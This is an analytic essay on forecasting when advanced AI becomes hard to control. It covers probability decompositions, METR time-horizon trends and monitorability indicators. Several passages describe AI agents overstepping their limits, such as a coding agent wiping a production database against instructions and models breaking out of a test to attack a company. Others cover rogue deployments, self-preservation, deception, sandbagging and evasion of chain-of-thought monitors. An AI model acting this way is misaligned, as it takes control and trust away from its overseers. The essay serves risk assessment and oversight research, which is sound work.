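# Forecasting When Advanced AI Becomes Hard to Control, and What Other Technologies' Security Records Can Add

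## What "hard to control" means and how to turn it into a question a forecast can answer

An AI agent is a system that makes plans to reach a goal and carries them out over many steps. It acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 scientists, company staff and officials, defines agents as doing this "with little to no human oversight". In practice, companies do oversee their agents by testing a model before putting it to use, watching it while it works and investigating when something goes wrong. They have reason to do so because developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and an error by an agent with access to live systems can cause damage before anyone has read its output.

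Forecasting loss of control means estimating when this oversight will stop being enough, and how likely a serious failure is before then. The date matters because most of the useful decisions have to be made before it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A probability with a date attached lets governments compare the risk with the time they need to prepare. Suppose an emergency shutdown system for data centres takes three years to authorise and build. A 10% chance of needing it within two years is a much stronger reason to start at once, and to restrict what AI agents can access in the meantime, than a 10% chance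 spread over thirty years.

### Loss of control and its three conditions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions, all of which must hold.

The systems must be capable enough to escape human control. Experts disagree on the exact combination of capabilities required, but the usual list includes acting autonomously over long periods, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitors, persuading people and copying themselves to new hardware. The systems must also have a harmful propensity, meaning that they use these abilities against human control. Somebody might instruct them to, but the more common worry is misalignment, where training leaves a model with goals its developers did not intend. In one small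 experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Finally, people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to escape control, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (the internet, rented computing power) and what it has permission to do.

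For a forecaster the conditions are also a way of splitting one unmanageable probability into three:

P(loss) = P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

With invented values of 60%, 20% and 50%, the product is 6%. It matters that the later factors are conditional on the earlier ones, because the last factor probably rises with the first. More capable agents are more useful, and competition pushes companies to give useful agents wider access. Estimating the three factors as if they were independent will tend to give too low a product. The split also helps locate disagreements. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues trace this dispute to differing expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment.

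In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete steps needed for self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. That judgement came before the incidents of the following summer, including one in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Part of it was out of date even before then. By the spring, agents were finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

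A forecaster also can't take a probability directly from the published experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", but they warn against treating this rating of the evidence's quality and direction as a likelihood. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment.

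### Degrees of loss

Definitions of loss of control differ enough to change a forecast. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that under this wording loss of control has arguably already happened, because a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control", and the database incident falls well short of that. If two forecasters expect the same events but use different definitions, one could therefore put the probability of "loss of control by 2028" at nearly 100% and the other at a few percent.

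Apollo's answer, in a playbook of November 2025, was to grade the event. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

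They arrived at these by reading 130 works on the risks of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They plotted the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), on a logarithmic scale from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion). The line between Deviation and Bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on that scale. That figure, adjusted for inflation, comes from a 2011 United States government assessment of what makes a disaster a national-level event.

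The thresholds are useful, but the graph is less so because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes, which means the points can only fall along a diagonal. The graph has no place for an event that does little damage but that nobody can stop, such as copies of an agent running for a year on hijacked computers. That kind of event is close to the centre of what a forecaster of control wants to know about. Even the cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion. Researchers have described large events in some detail but mostly neglected the small ones, which are likely to supply the data.

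In defining loss of control, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where control is extremely costly to regain from cases where regaining it is impossible. He separates them because the first kind calls for a response plan, while the second can only be prevented. The distinction also matters for forecasting, because if control can be regained, someone can still check who predicted the loss.

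### Sudden loss, gradual loss and handover

In some scenarios, loss of control would begin at a specific moment, as the word "loss" suggests, even if investigators only established the date afterwards. For example, an agent might disable its monitors, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control, and Gruetzemacher calls it adversarial.

Control can also be lost gradually, without any system resisting, as people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which describes how this could happen inside an organisation. As agents prove useful, operators may review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never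 meant to give. Gruetzemacher adds the case of many agents interacting faster than people can intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that human control "is not a binary state" but varies with the scale considered, up to humanity as a whole.

In a deliberate handover, by contrast, people knowingly authorise a system to act on its own judgement. This counts as a loss of control only if they can't take the authority back. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights still has control if it can return to manual operation in an hour. Once the engineers who knew the manual system have retired and the equipment is gone, the city has lost control, but nobody could say exactly when that happened.

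Much of the research covers only some kinds of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues leave out passive and delegated loss, and Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss in their chapter on the subject. A forecast built on this research has the same limits, which forecasters should state. For gradual loss, an annual drill would probably be a better measure than waiting for an event. Operators of critical services would be asked to run for a week without their AI systems, and the measure would be how many manage.

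### The vocabulary of forecasting

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to get a starting probability, and the base rate is how often the event happened in that set. To estimate the chance that agents run unnoticed inside an AI company, a forecaster could use every month in which a large developer ran agents internally. If this had happened twice in 200 company-months, the base rate would be 1% per company-month. Using break-ins by human hackers, who also try to stay hidden, could give a very different figure, and the arithmetic doesn't show which reference class is right.

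Base rates look backwards, and AI systems change quickly, so forecasters also need the hazard rate: the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazards in successive periods are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability that the event happens by the end of period n is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Two forecasters could agree that the hazard is 2% for the next six months and still disagree about the next two years. If the first expects it to stay at 2% per half-year, their two-year probability is 7.8%. If the second expects it to double every half-year, to 4%, 8% and 16%, theirs is 27.3%. The trend in the hazard therefore deserves at least as much argument as its present level.

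Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about one in five happen. Checking calibration takes many questions, so a single catastrophe isn't enough. Most of those questions will be smaller and sooner to settle, and a good record on them is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe.

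A resolution criterion is the written rule for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. With a good criterion, two people who disagree about AI reach the same verdict when given the same facts.

### Three questions

METR's findings suggest which milestones to ask forecasters about. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026 and concluded that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Since starting a rogue deployment,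 hiding it and keeping it running are separate milestones, forecasters can be asked one question about hiding, another about surviving a shutdown effort, and a third about loss of control in the full sense.

| Question | Dates | Judge | Resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will agents run unauthorised for 30 days before anyone discovers them? | Run begins in 2027 or 2028; verdict on 31 December 2029 | An independent evaluator with access to company logs | Agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI act for 30 consecutive days without the knowledge or permission of any responsible person, and logs confirm the dates |
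| Will a developer be unable to stop its own agents within a day? | Stop order falls in 2027 or 2028; verdict on 31 December 2029 | Three incident investigators, whom developers and regulators choose in advance | 24 hours after a developer orders a set of its agents stopped, one of them, or a copy it made, is still acting |
| Will people fail to regain control within a year? | Stop order falls in 2027 or 2028; verdict on 31 December 2029 | A standing international panel of experts, by majority vote | 365 days after a developer's stop order the agents or their copies are still acting, and ending this would cost over $1.4 billion or is impossible |

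Most of the wording is meant to close loopholes. The cost threshold, which is Apollo's line for a national-level event, keeps one forgotten copy on an old server from counting as a catastrophe. The phrase "any responsible person" excludes cases in which an employee sets agents to work for private ends, since that is misuse by a human who knows about it. The questions would also need to exclude tests in which staff let an agent run on purpose. Limiting the question about hidden agents to four companies makes it possible to answer, because METR has already had access to their internal models. A "no" would therefore not rule out hidden agents at other developers or among people who run openly downloadable models.

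Agents that are still acting after a year were also still acting after a day, so a forecast that gives a year-long failure a higher probability than a day-long one is mistaken. No such rule applies to the question about hidden agents, because a company might find its agents within an hour and still fail to stop them, or miss them for months and then switch them off at once.

The judges could use incident reports that the law now requires as evidence. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. These include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists models that deliberately evade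 their developer's safeguards, and gives a 24-hour deadline when lives are in imminent danger. In Europe, companies following the Code of Practice file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. These reports would be imperfect evidence, because a rogue deployment that hurt nobody might qualify in California only if the model deliberately evaded its developer's safeguards, and a report to a state office does not automatically reach the public or the judges.

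### Events that nobody sees

California's deadline runs from discovery, but the more completely a hidden agent evades detection, the less likely it is to enter any record. Forecasts of elections or earthquakes do not have this problem. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents after deployment may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. Bollinger and colleagues think it is worthwhile for outsiders to monitor public sources, such as transcripts that users share or records of internet infrastructure. They conclude, however, that these sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most revealing traces and an agent running on local machines leaves even fewer. Even when an event is noticed, it may not be clear at first who is responsible. Hugging Face went to the police in July 2026 before it knew whose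 models had attacked it.

How much does silence prove, then? Let p be the probability that the event happens and d the probability that somebody detects it by the verdict date if it does. After a period in which nobody has seen anything, the probability that it happened anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10% and detection works nine times in ten, finding no cases lowers the probability to about 1%. If detection works only two times in ten, finding none lowers it to about 8%, so the forecaster learns very little. The detection rate, d, is also unlikely to stay constant. The skills that make a rogue deployment more likely also make it harder to find, so a long run of years without a detected case could reflect safe agents or failing detectors. Hidden cases also make accurate forecasters look wrong. If half of all cases stay hidden, someone who correctly says 10% will see events about 5%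 of the time and appear to have overstated the risk.

The question about hidden agents needs three possible outcomes. It should resolve "yes" if a case is confirmed, "no" if a search that would probably have found one finds nothing, and otherwise remain unresolved. Counting unresolved questions as "no" would reward forecasters for predicting "no" when the detectors were too weak to settle the question.

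Retrospective audits can move some questions out of that last group. Developers would keep complete logs of what their agents did, and after the period closes, independent investigators would search them with better tools than existed at the time. To measure how well the search works, a separate team would plant harmless mock deployments beforehand. If it planted 20 and the auditors found 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 36% to 81%. METR has already run a similar exercise, in which a researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks in the role of a misbehaving model, but its aim was to test live monitoring.

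The remedy is only partial. A capable agent might alter or delete the logs, and an audit of company systems cannot reach copies that have left them. Mock deployments include only the evasions their designers thought of, so the measured detection rate is probably too high for the agents that matter most. Audits also need the company's consent unless the law requires them. In the table above, the verdict on agents that began running in January 2027 could come almost three years later.

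## Extrapolating what AI systems will be able to do

Forecasters usually start with capability because it has been measured for longer than the other two conditions for loss of control. Their preferred measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forecaster can plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and extend the line to estimate when it will cross a chosen level. The calculation is simple, but it is much harder to decide how far to trust the line and which level matters for control.

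### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Their tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where good timings are missing, METR uses expert estimates.

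An AI model, working as an agent with access to tools, then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can take this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

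METR does this for many models, then plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a finite date.

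A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The people METR times also start each task without prior context, as a new employee would, so someone who knew the project could finish a "27-hour" task sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

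### From a trend to a date

The first trend line, covering 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. METR (2026) re-estimated it in January with more tasks and found the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on new and harder tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

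The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. That is slower than METR's recent figures, and the estimate predates every model released in 2026. But the Institute also found exponential growth using different tasks, which makes it less likely that METR's trend is an accident of the tasks METR chose.

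To get a date, let H₀ be today's horizon, H* the horizon that matters and d the doubling time. Getting from one horizon to the other takes log₂(H*/H₀) doublings, so the waiting time is

T = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

Suppose the relevant horizon is a working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Getting there from 27 hours requires a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.63 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, T is about 9.5 months, which means early September 2027, and if each takes seven months, T is about 18 months, or roughly June 2028.

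Under this formula, if the true horizon today is half the measured one, AI systems will reach the threshold one doubling time later than forecast, however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

### Success half the time

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not measure at all. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, which can be much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first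 is nearly 11 times the second. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, the figures were about 16 hours and 4 hours, a factor of four.

The table applies both ratios to a 27-hour model and gives the months until its successors reach a working month.

| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success, if that horizon is 4 times shorter | 80% success, if it is 11 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
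| 3.6 months | 9.5 | 17 | 22 |
| 7 months | 18 | 32 | 42 |

METR finds very similar growth at both levels, so requiring higher reliability delays the date without changing the slope. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. On the curve above with k = 1, which fits the two figures for Mythos Preview, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of 16 minutes. Nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape at 99% reliability.

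The reliability level to use when forecasting loss of control depends on what happens to the agent when it fails. An agent needs to be very reliable if one clumsy attempt to disable a monitor would lead staff to shut it down. But if nobody notices failed attempts, it can keep trying, and even a 5% success rate could be enough. Retrying has limits, though, since GPT-5's results suggest that a model fails some tasks near its horizon every time.

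### When the tests run out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on only a few results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

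METR has responded by adding longer tasks. Its January update raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on long tasks requires a lot of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours.

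An independent reanalysis suggests that these problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date in the formula by about four months at the current pace. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could change too.

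Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it is. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and by early 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, so some of the growth in between was probably easy to achieve. That makes growth in those years a poor guide for extrapolating from a horizon of 27 hours.

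### Tests and real work

A more damaging objection is that even perfect measurements would describe the wrong kind of work. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes this case with data on how AI companies use their own models. The 80% horizon on actual research work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

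A constant gap between performance on tests and on real work would only delay the forecast date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay would be about 18 months. A widening gap would be a bigger problem for the forecast, because the doubling time would be longer for real work than for tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on just two data points, so these estimates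 are rough, but they suggest that Naam and METR could both be right, because agents are quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time but only slowly getting better at finishing short ones reliably.

The slow part may have causes other than the models. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, so a two-hour task in October may be harder than one in March. Agents' success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

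METR accepts much of the criticism. Its follow-up work found that agents do markedly worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores their work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, though from very different starting levels. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although their ratings had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

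The research group Epoch AI offers a reason for the split. It found progress speeding up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error on a large scale. A forecaster should therefore use the 3.6-month figure for abilities that developers can train this way, and assume slower progress for the rest.

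### AI that speeds up AI research

A constant doubling time assumes that research continues at the same pace, but AI now does part of that research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much difference this makes, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

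METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

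Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. There are also technical reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. The finding is best treated as a well-informed expert judgement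 with a wide uncertainty interval.

Even so, it undermines the straight line. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. The second step could weaken if researchers have plenty of AI labour but too few chips to run their experiments. Davidson thinks that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

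The loop matters more when the threshold is further away. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The horizon then reaches a working month after 8.7 months, instead of 9.5 with a constant doubling time, and a working year of 2,000 hours after 17 months instead of 22. If bottlenecks make each doubling take 10% longer, the waits are 10.3 and 29 months. The choice of model therefore moves the date by less than two months for a working month, but by about a year for a working year.

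Halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's finding would count the acceleration twice, since the models behind that figure already came out of the faster research. The finding also doesn't explain why horizons began to grow faster, because they were already doubling about every three months among models released in 2024 and 2025, mostly before the acceleration that METR measured.

Public data also lag behind the models companies have internally. The METR researchers learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, but the internal models make that hard to maintain.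 If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, its horizon today would be about 48 hours, and the horizon would reach a working month in six and a half months. This internal date is the relevant one for rogue deployments inside a company. A constant lag makes public data understate the current horizon but not its growth rate, though if companies start holding models back for longer, public data will understate the growth rate as well.

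### The horizon at which control becomes difficult

All of these calculations need a value for H*, and no experiment supplies one. The working month is a convenient round number. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR still planned to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. When METR assessed whether GPT-5 posed a catastrophic risk of this kind, it supplemented measured capability with two checks, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025): an AI review of the model's reasoning, to see whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and a list of questions for OpenAI.

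One obstacle to extrapolation is that METR's test tasks leave out what makes escaping control hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own account to list features of real work that the tasks mostly lack, such as competing agents and penalties for mistakes. An agent evading oversight would face both, since the people watching it would respond to what it did and one error could give it away. This suggests that, to escape, a model would need a time horizon on METR's tasks longer than the time a human would take to do the same work.

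A further reason to lower the threshold is that a rogue deployment lasting a year may never require a year-long task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up. A rogue deployment may likewise consist of thousands of short jobs and a few long ones. The hardest piece of work that can't be split would then set H*, and it might take a skilled person a week. The threshold also depends on oversight, because an agent needs less skill to stay hidden if nobody reads its logs.

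Forecasters should spread the probability over several thresholds. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to a working week of 40 hours, 30% to a working month, 30% to a working year, and the last 20% to the possibility that no horizon is enough because some other skill is the limit. Public models would cross those three thresholds after about 2, 9.5 and 22 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or after about 4, 18 and 44 months if it is seven months. The chance that models are capable enough within two years is then 80% with the shorter doubling time and 50% with the longer one. If the forecaster considers both equally likely, the chance is 65% within two years and 35% within one.

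These weights are invented, and changing them would affect the answer more than resolving most of the disputes about METR's measurements. The 65% also covers only capability, the first of the three factors in the probability of loss of control.

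## Tracking whether human oversight is weakening

The skill an agent needs to escape control depends partly on how well people can watch it. Forecasters therefore track oversight as well as capability, and most recent measurements concern monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

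The most informative evidence currently is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or between its actions. Developers typically monitor an agent by having another AI model read this text along with a record of the agent's actions, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If an agent is planning something its developer has forbidden, the plan may appear in the text before the agent acts on it. Developers lose that warning if the agent can plan without writing, or can leave out the parts that would reveal the plan.

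### Choosing what to track

An indicator is a measurable quantity that should change before or at the same time as the event being forecast, and the most useful ones change early. A count of escaped agents comes too late to serve as a warning, but testing how much a model can do without written reasoning can reveal a problem before any agent exploits it.

Evaluators also need to measure the indicator the same way each time. The yearly number of reported incidents isn't a consistent measure, because it rises when more people use agents or when a new law requires companies to report. Running a fixed set of tasks on every new model under the same conditions works better.

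Finally, an indicator should be hard to change by accident. Suppose a company trains a model until its chain of thought no longer sets off the monitor. The alarm rate falls, but the company cannot tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only stopped writing about it. Taylor, who led the Institute's work on the subject, therefore advises developers to keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they remain an independent check. Even a harmless change can distort an indicator. If a company shortens its models' reasoning to save money, monitors have less text to check, regardless of how the models behave.

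Few long data series on oversight exist at present. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on. Regulation may help. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, a 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

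### Two frameworks for combining the signs

Intelligence agencies use a method called "indications and warning" to detect approaching threats. They list in advance the signs that would precede an attack, then look for evidence of each. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted this method to AI. They chose seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

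Documented cases of these behaviours determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the cases come only from research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different deployments, and Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

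The framework is based on expert judgement and has no track record of prediction. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors drew on four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. The simulations showed how poorly policymakers understood loss of control, but they did not test whether the warning level rises before something goes wrong.

It would also be difficult to score. The think tank had already found all seven signs in experiments, academic research and real deployments by February 2026, so a forecaster no longer learns much when one appears. Forecasters now need to know how often each sign occurs, but the levels contain no rates. If agents cause ten incidents in a million runs one year and 100 in ten million the next, the incidents look more widespread although the risk per run has not changed. The levels are better suited to their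 other purpose, helping engineers and executives agree in advance on how to respond.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, took a more quantitative approach. They divide the risk into three factors and the factors into 13 aspects:

- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy.
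- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, cyberattack skills and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

Huang and colleagues use 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, to score each model on every aspect. They average these scores into three factor scores, then multiply the three together. The product resembles the three-part probability used earlier, with monitoring evasion in place of opportunity, but it is an index, so a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% probability.

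The index was tested on 13 models, each run through 20 variants of 20 simulated scenarios. A model failed if it achieved the harmful objective and an older AI model, checking the completed run, did not detect this. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. Squared, these figures mean that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation between pairs. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at identifying the situations in which a particular model will fail.

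With only 13 models, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because five of the models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Huang and colleagues used short tests to predict the same models' results on longer ones, in scenarios they had assembled from the same 13 aspects. That could save evaluators a lot of work, but it does not show that a score can predict what will happen in the world a year later. To test that, someone would have to publish scores for new models at release and compare them with the incidents that followed.

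GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. A forecaster who looked only at capability would have expected the two models to be about equally risky.

### Solving problems without written reasoning

Monitors that read the chain of thought work best when a model has to write in order to think. If a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to work out without writing, some of it must appear in the text. The Institute therefore measures how hard a problem models can solve without writing any steps.

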